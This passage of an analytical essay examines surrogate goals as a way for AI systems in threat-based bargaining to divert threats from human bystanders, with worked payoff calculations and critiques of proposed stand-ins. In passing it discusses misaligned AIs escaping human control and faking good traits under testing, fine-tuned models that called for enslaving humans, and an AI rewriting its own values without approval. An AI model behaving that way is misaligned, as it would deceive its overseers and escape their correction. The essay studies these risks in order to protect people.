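The target AI could also make the town a worse target. Oesterheld and colleagues mention committing the AI to give in less often to threats against the original goal, while treating surrogate threats as before. If the AI now concedes to threats against the town with probability 0.6, such a threat is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56 to the threatener. A threatener that is 90% confident in the surrogate goal expects 0.9 × 67.3 − 0.1 × 9 ≈ 59.7 from threatening the AI's money, so it switches to that threat. It would switch at any confidence above about 85%. If it doubts the AI's new commitment as much as it doubts the surrogate goal, the threshold is about 87%.

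But a threatener that ignores the stand-in now meets more refusals and causes more blackouts. Expected harm from such a threatener rises from 300 to 400. The target can go further in the same direction, always conceding to surrogate threats with probability 0.7:

| Probability of conceding to a threat against the town | What that threat is worth to the threatener | Confidence needed to switch | Expected harm if the threatener ignores the stand-in |
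|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 67 | 99.6% | 300 |
| 0.6 | 56 | 85% | 400 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 71% | 500 |
| 0.3 | 23 | 42% | 700 |

Oesterheld and colleagues think the main downside of a surrogate goal is that a threatener may ignore it, perhaps out of incompetence, so that the AI's behaviour changes for no benefit. For hostages, this means more threats are carried out. The researchers test the version that treats threats against the surrogate and threats against the original target alike, partly because it is harder to implement.

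Whether hostages should want the tougher policy depends on who is likely to threaten them. At 0.6, the town is better off on average than with no surrogate goal as long as fewer than three-quarters of threateners ignore the stand-in. If nearly all threateners are well informed but not quite certain, the tougher policy protects almost everybody, while equal treatment protects almost nobody. If many are crude systems that have never heard of surrogate goals, the tougher policy mostly produces blackouts. Even when towns are safer on average, a town facing one of the crude systems has a 40% chance of losing its power instead of 30%.

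Some threateners will give up on hostages entirely, because a threat worth 56 may be less attractive than another tactic worth 60. That makes the tougher policy look better. But a threatener that doesn't trust the stand-in sees only an AI that has become more stubborn, and it may want to punish the change. Baumann advises adopting the surrogate goal before any defence that hurts threateners, so that any punishment falls on the stand-in. This helps only once threateners believe in the surrogate goal.

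The target could instead concede more often to surrogate threats without changing its response to hostage threats. If it gives in to surrogate threats with probability 0.8, a fully trusted surrogate threat is worth 78.2, and threateners switch at a confidence of about 87%. That is nearly as effective as lowering the rate of conceding to hostage threats to 0.6, but a threatener that ignores the stand-in still causes only 300 in expected harm. However, the target's principal loses more computing capacity, which the threatener could later use against others. Hostages would generally prefer this version, but the people who build the target AI and bear the losses from its concessions may not.

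### When the blackout itself pays

In the worked example, the threatener saves only 1 by burning money instead of cutting the power. If it would also gain 2 from the blackout, perhaps because a competitor's factory is in the town, then cutting the power costs it only 8. The threat against the town is then worth 67.6, slightly more than the surrogate threat, so the threatener keeps threatening the town even if it isn't spiteful and doesn't care whether anyone suffers.

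Developers can offset a small side benefit from the blackout by reducing the threatener's loss from carrying out the surrogate threat. If the side benefit is 5, they could make the target as averse to the blackout as to a fire that would mean a loss of 4 for the threatener. But once the side benefit reaches 10, it cancels the threatener's loss from cutting the power, and no fire can involve a smaller loss. The target could still draw the threatener to the surrogate threat by conceding to it more often. After a refusal, though, the threatener might cut the power anyway, since it no longer needs a threat as a reason to do so.

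Reputation may be the most common side benefit. In Baumann's model of private information, it is one reason a threatener might carry out a threat at all. A blackout would intimidate every AI that cares about people, while burning money would intimidate only AIs with a matching surrogate goal. If few AIs have one, a threatener that expects many future negotiations will gain more from cutting the power. This also affects whether the two threats are equally credible, as DiGiovanni's definition requires, because a target may reasonably doubt that anyone would burn $900,000 after being refused if it earned them no useful reputation. The threatener could address this doubt by placing the money under a contract that destroys it automatically if the target refuses.

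### Threatening both at once

A threatener could target both the town and the money by threatening to cut the power and burn the money. This is easiest if the surrogate goal overlaps with the original one. In Baumann's example, Alice adopts the surrogate goal of preventing murder, and Bob can threaten both that goal and her life with a single death threat. The two goals should therefore be unrelated, so that the threatener has to spend resources on each separately.

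Even with unrelated goals, Bob may want to make his threat as large as possible. Baumann points out that it isn't enough for Alice to care more about the sphere than about her life, because Bob can still add the death threat. Suppose that in the worked example, threatening both raises the probability of a concession from 0.7 to 0.8. Carrying out both threats would reduce Bob's payoff by 10 + 9 = 19, so the double threat is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 19 = 76.2, well above the 67.3 from the surrogate threat alone. The town is back in danger, with an expected harm of 200.

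The solution, which Baumann recommends, is a surrogate goal without an upper limit, such as an aversion to platinum spheres that increases with their size. A threatener that wants more pressure can then make a bigger sphere. Burned money is also easy to scale up. If the target AI is as averse to a fire costing 18 as to both original punishments together, the larger fire also wins concessions with probability 0.8. It is worth 76.4 to the threatener, slightly more than the double threat. The town is then safe again, provided that the stand-in remains harmless at any size, which is not true of all stand-ins.

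The target AI's aversion to the stand-in has to keep growing to match anything the threatener could add, such as a second town or a longer blackout. If the aversion levels off at some point, a threatener that has reached that point will start adding people. A blackout that several AIs care about also puts pressure on all of them at once, while a fire that only one of them minds puts pressure only on that one.

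A threatener may also lack the resources to threaten the stand-in. An AI that has broken into a power grid can threaten a large city even if it has almost no money, because the main downside of carrying out the threat is the risk of retaliation. But it cannot credibly threaten to burn $900,000 that it doesn't have. To draw such a threatener away from the city, the target AI would have to care about the loss of something the threatener does have, such as computing time.

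## Which AI systems must adopt the surrogate goal

A surrogate goal protects hostages only if the AI being pressured through threats to them has that goal and the threatener recognises it. An AI that would make concessions to keep the town's power on needs a surrogate goal.

The clearest candidate is an AI aligned with human interests. Rivals can put strong pressure on it by threatening people, and it has a strong reason of its own to adopt the goal. In Baumann's model of private information, the benefit of a surrogate goal grows with T, the target's loss from an executed threat, but the bargaining power the target gives up doesn't. So an AI that sees a blackout as a disaster gains more from adopting the goal than one that sees it as a minor loss.

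This is a problem when an AI cares about people only a little. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research proposals on advanced AI, discusses what people should want from AIs that escape human control. One hope is that such an AI would care enough about humans to give them a small utopia instead of killing them, while using most of the universe for its own ends. The AI would give up very little by doing this, because the solar system is a negligible fraction of the resources it could reach.

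But an AI that would give up a tiny share of the universe for humans might also give one to a rival that threatens them, which could be worth a great deal to the rival. The AI would have little reason to adopt a surrogate goal, since T would be small. Humans may therefore be especially at risk when an AI cares about them just enough to make them worth threatening.

### Indifferent AIs and threateners

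An AI that is indifferent to humans might still adopt a surrogate goal to protect its own hardware. That could spare some bystanders the side effects of an executed threat, but it does not protect hostages, because no threat against them was aimed at this AI.

The threatener doesn't need a surrogate goal either. Having one would only protect what the threatener cares about when someone else threatens it. The town needs the threatener to target the stand-in. DiGiovanni includes this choice in the SPI, where one agent adopts a surrogate goal and the other threatens that goal whenever this threat would take fewer resources to carry out.

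A threatener that commits too early can lose the ability to change its threat. Suppose it deploys a subagent with fixed instructions to cut the power unless the target AI hands over the data centre. A day later it learns about the surrogate goal and would rather burn money, but it can no longer change the instructions. DiGiovanni warns about such hasty, crude commitments. A more careful threatener would let its subagent switch to any substitute that the target minds equally.

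Baumann finds it conceivable that threateners would help spread the idea by explaining surrogate goals to future targets, presumably in exchange for slightly better terms. An AI may be the target in one dispute and the threatener in the next, so developers who want to protect bystanders would have to prepare it for both roles.

### Going around the AI

The threatener can also ignore the AI and pressure its human principals. It could threaten to black out the town unless the directors of the company that owns the AI order the transfer of the data centre. The directors dread a blackout and don't care if the threatener burns its own money.

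It would be hard to give the directors a surrogate goal. For humans, Baumann suggests only, in a footnote, that a society might manage to instil a somewhat arbitrary goal in its next generation if everyone supported it. He also mentions, as a debatable example, that people's strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books might count as a surrogate goal for the success of a country or religion, though presumably nobody planned this.

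Whether the threatener gains by bypassing the AI depends on how likely the directors are to concede. In the worked example, the threatener expects 67.3 from the surrogate threat against the AI. If the directors would concede to a threat against the town with probability 0.7, as the AI would, threatening them is worth 67, so the threatener still prefers the surrogate threat. Above a probability of about 0.703, it does better to threaten the directors with harm to the town. The directors have to answer to the town's residents, so they could easily be that much more likely to concede than their AI.

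The company could give the AI sole authority over the data centre so that the directors couldn't hand it over, but then they also couldn't step in if the AI bargained badly. The directors could instead delegate only the response to threats, but the AI would then have to tell threats from ordinary offers, as it would with a dormant surrogate goal.

### Several AIs that care about the same town

In a world with many AIs, one AI's surrogate goal may not be enough. In Baumann's example, Alice's relatives don't want her to die either, but each of them adopts a different, unrelated surrogate goal. A threat to kill Alice puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make a platinum sphere puts pressure only on her, so the threatener may go back to threatening her life.

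The same can happen to the town. Suppose three AIs care about it, and each has computing capacity worth 100 to the threatener. Each concedes to a threat with probability 0.7, independently of the others. As before, cutting the power lowers the threatener's payoff by 10, and carrying out a surrogate threat lowers it by 9. The threatener demands capacity from all three AIs and cuts the power once if any of them refuses.

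All three concede with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so there is a blackout with probability 0.657. The threatener expects

3 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.657 × 10 ≈ 203.4.

If each AI has its own stand-in, the threatener has to make three surrogate threats and may have to carry out all of them. It then expects

3 × (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 9) = 201.9.

This is less than 203.4, so the threatener goes back to the town even though every AI that cares about the town has a surrogate goal. If the three AIs share a stand-in, a single fire puts pressure on all of them, and the threatener expects

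3 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.657 × 9 ≈ 204.1.

Now it prefers the fire. The threatener can also combine threats when only some of the AIs have a surrogate goal:

| How the threatener presses the three AIs | What it expects | Chance of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| All three through the town | 203.4 | 65.7% |
| One through its stand-in, two through the town | 202.2 | 51% |
| Two through a shared stand-in, one through the town | 202.4 | 30% |
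| Each through its own stand-in | 201.9 | 0% |
| Two through a shared stand-in, one through its own | 202.7 | 0% |
| All three through a shared stand-in | 204.1 | 0% |

Threatening the surrogate goal works better than threatening the town only if all three AIs adopt the same one. If only one or two adopt a surrogate goal, or if one of the three chooses a different one, the threatener does best to pressure all three by threatening the town. The town is then exactly as exposed as if none of them had adopted a surrogate goal.

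Separate stand-ins can still attract the threatener if it loses sufficiently less by carrying out a surrogate threat than by causing a blackout. A blackout loses it 10. With three AIs, it would have to lose less than about 7.3 on each surrogate threat it carried out, and with ten AIs, less than about 3.2. The threshold is also low if the three AIs are copies of one model and always respond alike. A single threat against the town is then worth 207, and separate stand-ins attract the threatener only if it would lose less than about 3.3 on each threat.

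The comparison depends on the AIs conceding as readily to a joint threat as to an individual one, which they may not do. If three AIs face the same threat, conceding saves the town only if the other two also concede, which has a 49% chance of happening. An AI that takes this into account has less reason to concede. If the joint threat lowered each AI's probability of conceding from 70% to 69.4%, the threatener would prefer to threaten the three separate stand-ins. A shared stand-in is more robust, because a threat against it leaves each AI in the same position as a joint threat against the town and is still easier to carry out.

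### Matching the stand-ins to the goals

Giving every AI the same stand-in can keep the towns safe but make the AIs easier to extort. Suppose the three AIs each care about a different town. Without surrogate goals, the threatener has to make three separate threats, worth 67 each or 201 in total. With a shared stand-in, the threatener can threaten all three AIs with a single fire and expects 204.1. An AI that nobody would otherwise have threatened could also lose resources in a dispute over another AI's town. For this reason, Baumann thinks that agents whose goals only partly overlap may not want to share a surrogate goal.

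His proposed solution is a mapping that preserves the distances between goals. If f assigns a stand-in to each original goal and d measures how far apart two goals are, then for any goals x and y,

d(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y).

Any two AIs' surrogate goals overlap as much as their original goals do, so a threat against a surrogate goal puts pressure on the same agents as the original threat would have.

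This could be fairly simple for towns. Each town could have its own platinum sphere of a particular diameter, and each AI would mind that sphere exactly as much as it minds a blackout in the town. An AI that cares about two towns would mind two spheres. Real values are much harder to compare than lists of towns, and Baumann doesn't say how to measure the distance between values.

A surrogate goal about burned money must be defined with similar care. If each AI minds only when a threatener burns money because that AI refused, the AIs have separate surrogate goals, even though all the goals involve money. To share a surrogate goal, all the AIs that care about the town would have to mind any burning of money that replaces a blackout there, whichever AI refused.

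The AIs or their developers would also have to agree on a mapping, which Baumann considers a difficult coordination problem because the choice of stand-ins is arbitrary. Agents that want different stand-ins could pick long random numbers. Agents that want the same one but can't communicate would need a Schelling point, an option each expects the others to choose. Burning money may be closer to one than a sphere of exactly 42.82 cm.

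Even with an agreed mapping, some agents may do better by departing from it. An AI might prefer an uncommon surrogate goal, hoping that fewer threateners will target it, or a very common one if the agents that share it are powerful enough to forbid threats against it. Baumann raises both possibilities but does not claim to know what such choices would lead to, because multi-agent threats are still poorly understood.

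In the example with three AIs, an AI that really cares about the town has little to gain from choosing its own stand-in, because the threatener would then go back to threatening the town. It has more to gain when the others can partly protect the town without it. Suppose two AIs share a stand-in that the threatener loses only 6 by destroying. The threatener then does best to threaten the stand-in when dealing with those two, and the town only when dealing with the third. The chance of a blackout falls from 65.7% to 30%, which also benefits the third AI, while the other two lose bargaining power.

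### Judging an AI by what other AIs care about

A threatener may not study its target closely enough to notice a surrogate goal. In Baumann's example of a fist fight, your opponent assumes that a punch in the face will work because all humans dislike being hit there. If you said that you minded a light tap on the chest even more, your opponent wouldn't believe you. Baumann concludes that in such cases nobody can really adopt a surrogate goal alone. Most of the population would have to endorse it and react accordingly, which may partly explain why surrogate goals are so rare among humans.

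A threatener that has dealt with many AIs trained to avoid deaths will likewise expect the next one to care about people but not about burned money. In the example with a single target, the threatener needed to be 99.6% confident that the target had the surrogate goal. If it judges an AI only by what AIs in general care about, about 99.6% of AIs would need to have the goal. The figure would be about 87% if those AIs also conceded to threats against people 60% of the time instead of 70%.

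AIs may be easier to inspect than human fighters, but a threatener might choose not to inspect them. DiGiovanni notes that agents could have an incentive to consider only coarse facts about a counterpart, such as whether it uses SPIs at all, because they fear being exploited if they respond to finer details. For instance, a target could choose its commitments so that any threatener that examines them is better off backing down.

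The relevant population could, however, be just the copies of a single model. If a developer gave every copy the same surrogate goal, a threatener would only need to know which model it was dealing with. The largest developers are therefore especially important, since each could change what threateners expect from a large share of the AIs they meet.

### Influencing AIs that nobody controls

Some of the AIs that would need a surrogate goal may be misaligned, and humans may have no control over them by the time the goal matters. Forethought suggests that their developers could still have shaped them earlier. Even if nobody finds a way to make AIs corrigible (willing to accept human correction), other traits might be easier to influence, such as how spiteful an AI is and whether it wants humans to do well by their own standards.

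The proposed method is to study how training data, prompts and training techniques affect a model's personality, and then choose the ones that tend to produce good traits. Developers could also fine-tune a model on the behaviour they want. But they can do this only in situations they can stage, and the behaviour may not carry over to a strange future in which humans have lost control. Forethought suspects that fine-tuning is more likely than larger changes to a model's architecture or initial training data to produce a shallow fix.

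A lack of spite might arise fairly often under ordinary training, so developers could train several models under different conditions and deploy the best one. Forethought calls even this a hail-mary effort, because the models might realise what the developers were testing for and fake a lack of spite. But ordinary training is unlikely to produce a surrogate goal, such as an aversion to burned money that matches an aversion to blackouts almost exactly. Developers would have to train it in deliberately, and the result might be shallow.

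Training a model to have an odd aversion could also have side effects. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists several studies of how narrow training can change a model's character broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave malicious advice and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. Anders Cairns Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 only on unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and about 16% of its answers to similar test questions were misaligned.

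A strong aversion to platinum spheres is an unusual preference too, but it might not have the same effect. Betley and colleagues found that the broader misalignment didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Explaining the purpose of a surrogate goal during training might help in the same way, but these studies didn't test that.

Misaligned threateners may be easier to influence. Even a threatener with bad values could choose to burn money instead of cutting the power, as long as it understands surrogate goals and recognizes that targeting the surrogate serves it better. DiGiovanni suggests that AI companies could include good material about SPIs in their training data. A misaligned AI would have no obvious reason to resist learning about SPIs, because they benefit it too.

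Developers might also pay for cooperation. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes compensating a misaligned AI for helping to make future AIs safe, by donating to a foundation that furthers the AI's interests. Developers could offer a similar deal to an AI that agreed to adopt a surrogate goal or to threaten only stand-ins. But the AI would have to trust the humans to pay, and the humans would have to trust the AI to keep its word after they had lost control of it. Paying AIs not to threaten people could also give AIs a reason to acquire the means to make such threats.

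If developers manage to make a misaligned AI care about humans, they should also try to give it a surrogate goal, because its concern gives rivals a reason to take humans hostage.

### When the goal has to be in place

The worry that surrogate goals must precede all other bargaining commitments can apply even before the AI exists. DiGiovanni quotes an example from Oesterheld, who imagines that in 20 years he will instruct an AI to manage his resources. It would be a problem if he made many decisions differently in the meantime, such as how to train his AI systems, because he knew he would use surrogate goals anyway.

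Waiting could also close off the option. DiGiovanni and colleagues have shown that agents would each choose to join certain SPIs, but in their published results they assume the agents commit independently. If one agent moves first and the others respond, the incentives may be different, and if an AI waits too long, its counterpart could lose its reason to take part. In the example with three AIs, all three need the shared stand-in, so the town remains exposed until the slowest developer acts.

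Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a more general reason to act early. Some deals benefit everyone only while the outcome is uncertain, so the parties have to make them before they have had time to reflect. An agreement on stand-ins could be one. While developers don't know whether their own AI will end up making threats or receiving them, they all have a reason to want a neutral mapping. Once they know, the developer whose AI is likely to make threats may hold out for a more favorable one.

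However, a surrogate goal adopted in haste could be badly calibrated, and changing it later might make threateners doubt that it will last. DiGiovanni's agenda therefore focuses mainly on getting developers to keep the option open. DiGiovanni gives less weight to the risk that AIs remain able to use SPIs but don't do so before conflicts break out, because asking developers to preserve an option is less controversial than asking them to prioritise SPIs now. People in the town might see this differently, since an unused option doesn't protect their electricity supply.

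### Letting an AI change its own values

Developers could also block surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a company that strictly forbids its AI from changing the AI's values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve the change, and the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception that lets the AI adopt a surrogate goal when it cannot check with humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment.

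In that scenario, the exception comes too late to protect human bystanders. It could still protect animals, digital minds or other sentient beings that a later conflict might threaten. It would matter more to humans in less extreme cases, when they are alive but an attack has cut their communications, or when the conflict is moving too fast for anyone to consult them.

There are good safety reasons for the original rule. An AI that can rewrite its own values can also rewrite the ones that make it accept correction, and its developers may not find out until it is too late. Under the exception, the AI would have to decide whether it had lost contact with humans and whether the new goal was a harmless surrogate. A misaligned AI could abuse both judgements, and even an honest AI could get them wrong. An enemy might also cut the AI's communications and then try to persuade it to adopt a harmful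 goal.

Developers can avoid much of this conflict by choosing the surrogate goal themselves before they deploy the AI. They could test the goal and make it dormant. They could also leave the AI's values alone and train it to follow concession equivalence as a rule. Either way, the AI wouldn't have to change its own values in an emergency. The exception would then be needed only if the developers hadn't thought of surrogate goals in time, or if the one they chose had stopped working.

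*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, provided that the AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Such an AI wouldn't need an exception to fixed values to adopt a surrogate goal. But it might also reason its way out of the goal, since an aversion to somebody else burning their own money is hard to defend except as a way of protecting the town. Forethought proposes experiments to test whether language models can keep a surrogate goal when they modify themselves or design their successors.

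## Stand-in targets whose destruction still does harm

Even if every AI that cares about the town has the right surrogate goal and every threatener responds to it, threateners will still carry out some threats. They will destroy the stand-in instead of cutting the power, so bystanders are safe only if destroying the stand-in hurts nobody.

### What "harmless" has to mean

Published definitions require less than that. DiGiovanni's, for instance, requires only that a surrogate threat not harm the target's original goal. If the target AI cares only about one company, a threat to poison a lake the company never uses would qualify, even though the people who fish there could lose their livelihoods.

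A definition that protects bystanders has to look at what happens after a refusal. It compares how people fare if the threatener drops the matter with how they fare if it carries out the surrogate threat. Let w_i be how well individual i fares. The stand-in is harmless if

w_i(threat carried out) ≥ w_i(threat dropped)

for everyone who could come to harm, except the threatener and its principal. Those two have to lose something, since the surrogate threat must cost the threatener about as much as the original. "Everyone" includes animals, and it includes digital minds and the target AI itself if they can suffer.

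Almost no stand-in will meet this standard perfectly, so the size of the shortfall matters. In the worked example, a blackout does harm of 1,000, and the expected harm to the town is 300. If destroying the stand-in does harm of 50 instead, the expected harm falls to 15. That is a large improvement overall, but the remaining harm may fall on different people. If burning the stand-in fills a neighbourhood with toxic smoke, its residents are worse off than if the AI had never had a surrogate goal.

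### Spheres, water guns and clouds

Baumann's platinum sphere would weigh about 880 kg and contain metal worth tens of millions of dollars. Casting it would use up very little of that value, because Bob could melt the sphere down afterwards and sell the platinum. He would lose the full value only if he kept the metal out of use for good. The world could spare that much platinum once, but industry needs it for catalytic converters and some cancer drugs, so the harm would grow with every sphere.

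Baumann suggests also specifying a temperature or a complex, irregular shape for the sphere, which would make it less likely that one turns up by accident. But keeping 880 kg of platinum hot takes energy for as long as the sphere has to exist.

Being shot with a water gun is another common example. The water hurts nobody, though a passer-by might mistake the gun for a real one. The target's reaction could do more damage. In one version, the members of a caravan lie down as if dead when bandits hit them with a toy gun, and stay down until the robbery is over. Anyone relying on the members for protection is then as exposed as if the members had really died. An AI that shut itself down in response to a surrogate attack would likewise fail everyone who depended on its services.

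A computer simulation of clouds seems less harmful. It needs no metal or weapons, and it is hard to see what in it could suffer. It does use electricity, and the amount depends on how much the threatener has to spend on the simulation.

### What the threatener loses and what the world loses

Two surrogate threats can cost the threatener the same amount but differ enormously in how much they harm everyone else. If the threatener burns $900,000 worth of wheat, there is less wheat for other people. If it burns $900,000 in banknotes instead, the goods it could have bought still exist, and other people can buy them. Burning the notes also makes everyone else's money worth slightly more, or benefits the government if the central bank prints replacements.

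This makes burned money the most promising of the usual stand-ins, although burning it can still hurt people who depend on the threatener. If the threatener runs clinics and burns the money it had set aside for nurses' wages, its patients lose care, and they are bystanders. The harm depends on what the threatener would otherwise have done with the money. If it would have bought weapons, bystanders may be better off.

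Burning money can also start a wider fire or give off smoke. When Oesterheld and colleagues wrote scenarios in which money burns but nobody has made a threat, they recognised that an agent might have good reason to prevent the fire because of its other consequences. Sending digital money to an account that nobody can ever open would avoid this problem.

The simulated clouds look worse by this measure. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, $900,000 buys nine million kilowatt-hours, enough to supply more than 800 American homes for a year. If the threatener drew that power from the town's own grid during a shortage, carrying out the surrogate threat could cause the blackout it was meant to replace. Much of what the threatener would lose by cutting the power may be fines and damages, which transfer money but use up few resources. Spending $900,000 on electricity instead would use up the resources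 needed to generate it.

### When the stakes grow

A stand-in target with no upper limit keeps an escalating threat away from hostages, as Baumann intends, but the escalation may use up things that people need.

A platinum sphere two metres across would weigh about 90 tonnes, roughly half of what the world's mines produce in a year. Because mass grows with the cube of the diameter, a sphere five metres across would weigh about 1,400 tonnes. Simulations could also require very large amounts of electricity. One that had to cost as much as a $100 billion war would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, close to what Japan uses in a year. Electricity prices would rise long before anyone bought that much, including for households with no connection to the conflict.

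*The puzzle of war*, an essay on why wars happen, observes that any war destroys resources that the two sides could have bargained over. Carrying out a surrogate threat that uses up metal, energy or farmland on the scale of a war would spare the people who would have died in the fighting, but much of this waste would remain.

Money scales better as a stand-in because a threatener that wants to burn more cash than it has can first sell its factories, which go on working for their new owners. But selling them requires buyers and a currency that people still accept. Two AIs that between them controlled most of the world's mines and power plants might have nobody to sell to, and they might not use money at all. The stakes would be highest in that case, and their stand-ins would have to be physical.

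One response is to cut off the AI's utility function at a certain level, so that losses past that level no longer count. Baumann mentions this proposal, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, as a way to reduce the size of threats, but does not compare it with surrogate goals in detail. If the cut-off applies only to the stand-in, a threatener that reaches it will add hostages. If it applies to everything the AI cares about, adding hostages gains the threatener nothing, but the AI is then indifferent to any harm past the cut-off. That is dangerous if the AI makes decisions about towns, because it might treat a blackout in ten towns as no worse than a blackout in five.

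A threatener and its target might also be able to settle before anything is destroyed. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared a surrogate goal to a large bounty. A threatener would have to prove that its threat would have had a significant chance of causing extreme harm and would have coerced the target. The target would then give the threatener a slightly better result than making the threat would have achieved. In the worked example, the target might hand over computing capacity worth a little more than 67, and no threat would be carried out.

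Christiano found it incredibly complicated to tell whether this would work. The bounty also lacks one advantage of an ordinary surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a surrogate goal doesn't require anyone to judge the strength of the threatener's position, whereas a payment for being left in peace has to match what the threatener could otherwise have expected. The two sides might disagree about that figure and end up in the same kind of conflict.

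### Stand-ins that overlap with what people value

Baumann advises against giving Alice a surrogate goal of preventing murder out of concern for her interests, but the goal is more dangerous to strangers. It makes Alice care about anyone's murder, so Bob can threaten to kill someone she has never met instead of threatening her. Under her original goals, that threat would have put little or no pressure on her. To protect bystanders, the stand-in target must be unrelated to everyone's interests, including those of people its designers never considered.

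Few developers would give an AI the surrogate goal of preventing murder, but they could easily choose a stand-in target without noticing that destroying it does milder harm. For example, the surrogate goal might be to prevent the demolition of derelict buildings, where people sometimes sleep, or the felling of a forest that nobody owns but many animals live in.

Attacking the stand-in must take the threatener as much effort and risk as attacking the real target, which makes it more tempting to choose a stand-in that overlaps with the real target. The closest match for the town's power supply might be a disused substation on the same grid. To switch it off, the threatener would have to break through the same defences and risk the same prosecution as to black out the town. But a mistake might black out the town. Accidents of this kind turned limited strikes into all-out nuclear war in Payne's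 simulated crises. Burning money is a less exact match, but it keeps the threatener away from the grid.

### Stand-ins that might suffer

In the same 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Robert Wiblin, used flying horses as an example of a stand-in. Unlike a platinum sphere, a flying horse could presumably suffer as much as an ordinary one. A threatener that made it only to upset an AI would have little reason to look after it. If the AI's aversion grew with the number of horses, the threatener might make thousands.

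It is harder to judge whether destroying a digital stand-in does harm. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, write that human norms may not always suit digital minds, and that some of these minds might be sentient or have other claims to moral status. Nobody has a reliable test for sentience or moral status. A simulated cloud is very unlikely to feel anything. A detailed simulation of a person in pain is much more worrying, and simulated animals fall somewhere in between.

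The AIs in the conflict may not care whether destroying a stand-in target harms anyone. Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) warns that even an AI with exactly the goals its makers intended might ignore minds that seem strange or cannot speak for themselves. Its examples are suffering subroutines (parts of a program that can suffer) and animals inside simulations of the past. Such an AI and its makers could agree on a stand-in full of suffering minds and consider it harmless.

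Simulated wars raise this problem on a large scale. DiGiovanni discusses agents that accept the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Predicting how a war would end may require modelling how soldiers respond to fear or when civilians give up. The more accurate these models are, the more they may resemble the people they represent.

A simulation may also have to run many times to give reliable odds. Suppose a real war would kill 100,000 people, and the AIs simulate it 10,000 times with the same number of deaths in each run, for a total of a billion simulated deaths. If there is a 1% chance that the simulated people are sentient, and their deaths would then matter as much as human deaths, the expected loss is equivalent to ten million human deaths, a hundred times the loss in the real war. The simulation has a lower expected loss than the war only if the chance of sentience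 is below one in 10,000. One might reasonably give a simulated death less weight, especially if the simulation leaves out pain, but the number of runs can outweigh a large discount.

Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* argues that simulated tests can be more ethical than real ones because they can reduce risks to the outside world, reduce the participants' risk of suffering or allow the participants to consent. A simulated war would almost automatically reduce risks to the outside world, but its designers would have to take extra steps to reduce suffering or obtain consent. They could use statistical models of armies instead of models of individual soldiers, or use AI systems that had agreed to take part. The warring AIs would have to accept that either option might make the prediction less accurate.

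If the target AI can feel distress, it may also suffer from the fire, perhaps as much as it would from a blackout. This doesn't count against the surrogate goal when the alternative is a blackout, since the AI would have suffered then too. But if many AIs share the stand-in, copies of the AI that take no part in the dispute may learn about the fire and suffer as well. The surrogate goal itself puts these bystanders at risk.

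An AI that followed concession equivalence only as a rule would have nothing to be upset about, but it would have an incentive to break the rule. How much this trade-off matters depends on two open questions: how likely the AI is to have feelings, and whether a strong preference in an AI comes with anything like distress when events go against it.

### Stand-ins whose destruction does good

Baumann also considers giving the AI an aversion to something good. For example, the target AI might be as averse to the threatener donating $900,000 to a children's hospital as it is to a blackout. If the target refuses thirty of a hundred threats and the threatener carries those out, the hospital receives $27 million. Baumann extends the idea to a stand-in close to an ideal outcome, so that carrying out the worst threats would bring about something like a utopia.

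Baumann calls this variant "particularly brittle" and says it is difficult to keep the surrogate goal from interfering with the AI's other goals. An AI whose surrogate goal is to prevent platinum spheres may waste some effort on preventing them, but one whose surrogate goal is to prevent donations to a hospital may sabotage the hospital's fundraising. He suggests that a dormant surrogate goal might solve this, but patients would suffer whenever the AI mistook an ordinary donation for a threat.

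It is also hard to make a good deed cost the right amount. A threatener that gives money to a hospital may earn gratitude or a tax deduction and so lose less than $900,000. One that already planned to donate can present the gift as a threat and demand computing capacity in return for withholding it. If the target concedes, the hospital loses money it would otherwise have received.

Baumann quotes a related idea from Armstrong, which came up in a discussion of how to keep an AI from accidentally making things as bad as possible. Let B₁ and B₂ be two excellent outcomes, and define

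U(B₁) = 1, U(B₂) = −1, and U = 0 for everything else.

Under certain assumptions about which mixtures of outcomes are possible, an agent that maximises U and an agent that minimises it both bring about something excellent. This would also address Yudkowsky's fear that an error could flip the sign of an AI's goals. But an AI that could affect neither B₁ nor B₂ would be indifferent between an ordinary day in the town and a blackout, because both score zero. To protect the townspeople, it would need to care about much more than U.

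### Tests for a stand-in

Developers who cannot foresee every victim might want to leave the choice open, and have the AI care about whichever stand-in it would pick if it could work out all the details. Baumann considers indirect surrogate goals of this kind, but a threatener cannot threaten something that nobody has identified. Unless it can work out the answer itself, it may go back to threatening the town. Somebody therefore has to check specific stand-ins in advance, and could ask of each one:

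- **Outsiders:** Would anyone other than the threatener and its principal be worse off than if the threatener had dropped the matter?
- **Resources:** Does the threatener lose money or other claims on goods, or does it use up the goods themselves?
- **Scale:** Would the answers stay the same if the threat were a thousand times larger?
- **Accidents:** If the threatener made a mistake while carrying out the threat, could it hit the original target or anything else people need?
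- **Sentience:** Is there a realistic chance that the stand-in can suffer, or that AIs with the surrogate goal suffer when the threatener destroys it?
- **Misfires:** If the AI mistook an ordinary event for a threat, would its reaction hurt anyone?

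## Why a gain for the fighting AIs can be a loss for bystanders

A surrogate goal is one kind of SPI. Others include fighting a war in a simulation or drawing lots instead of fighting. All SPIs guarantee that no player in the game ends up worse off. The town isn't a player, so two AIs can keep this guarantee and still leave the town without power.

### The Demand Game

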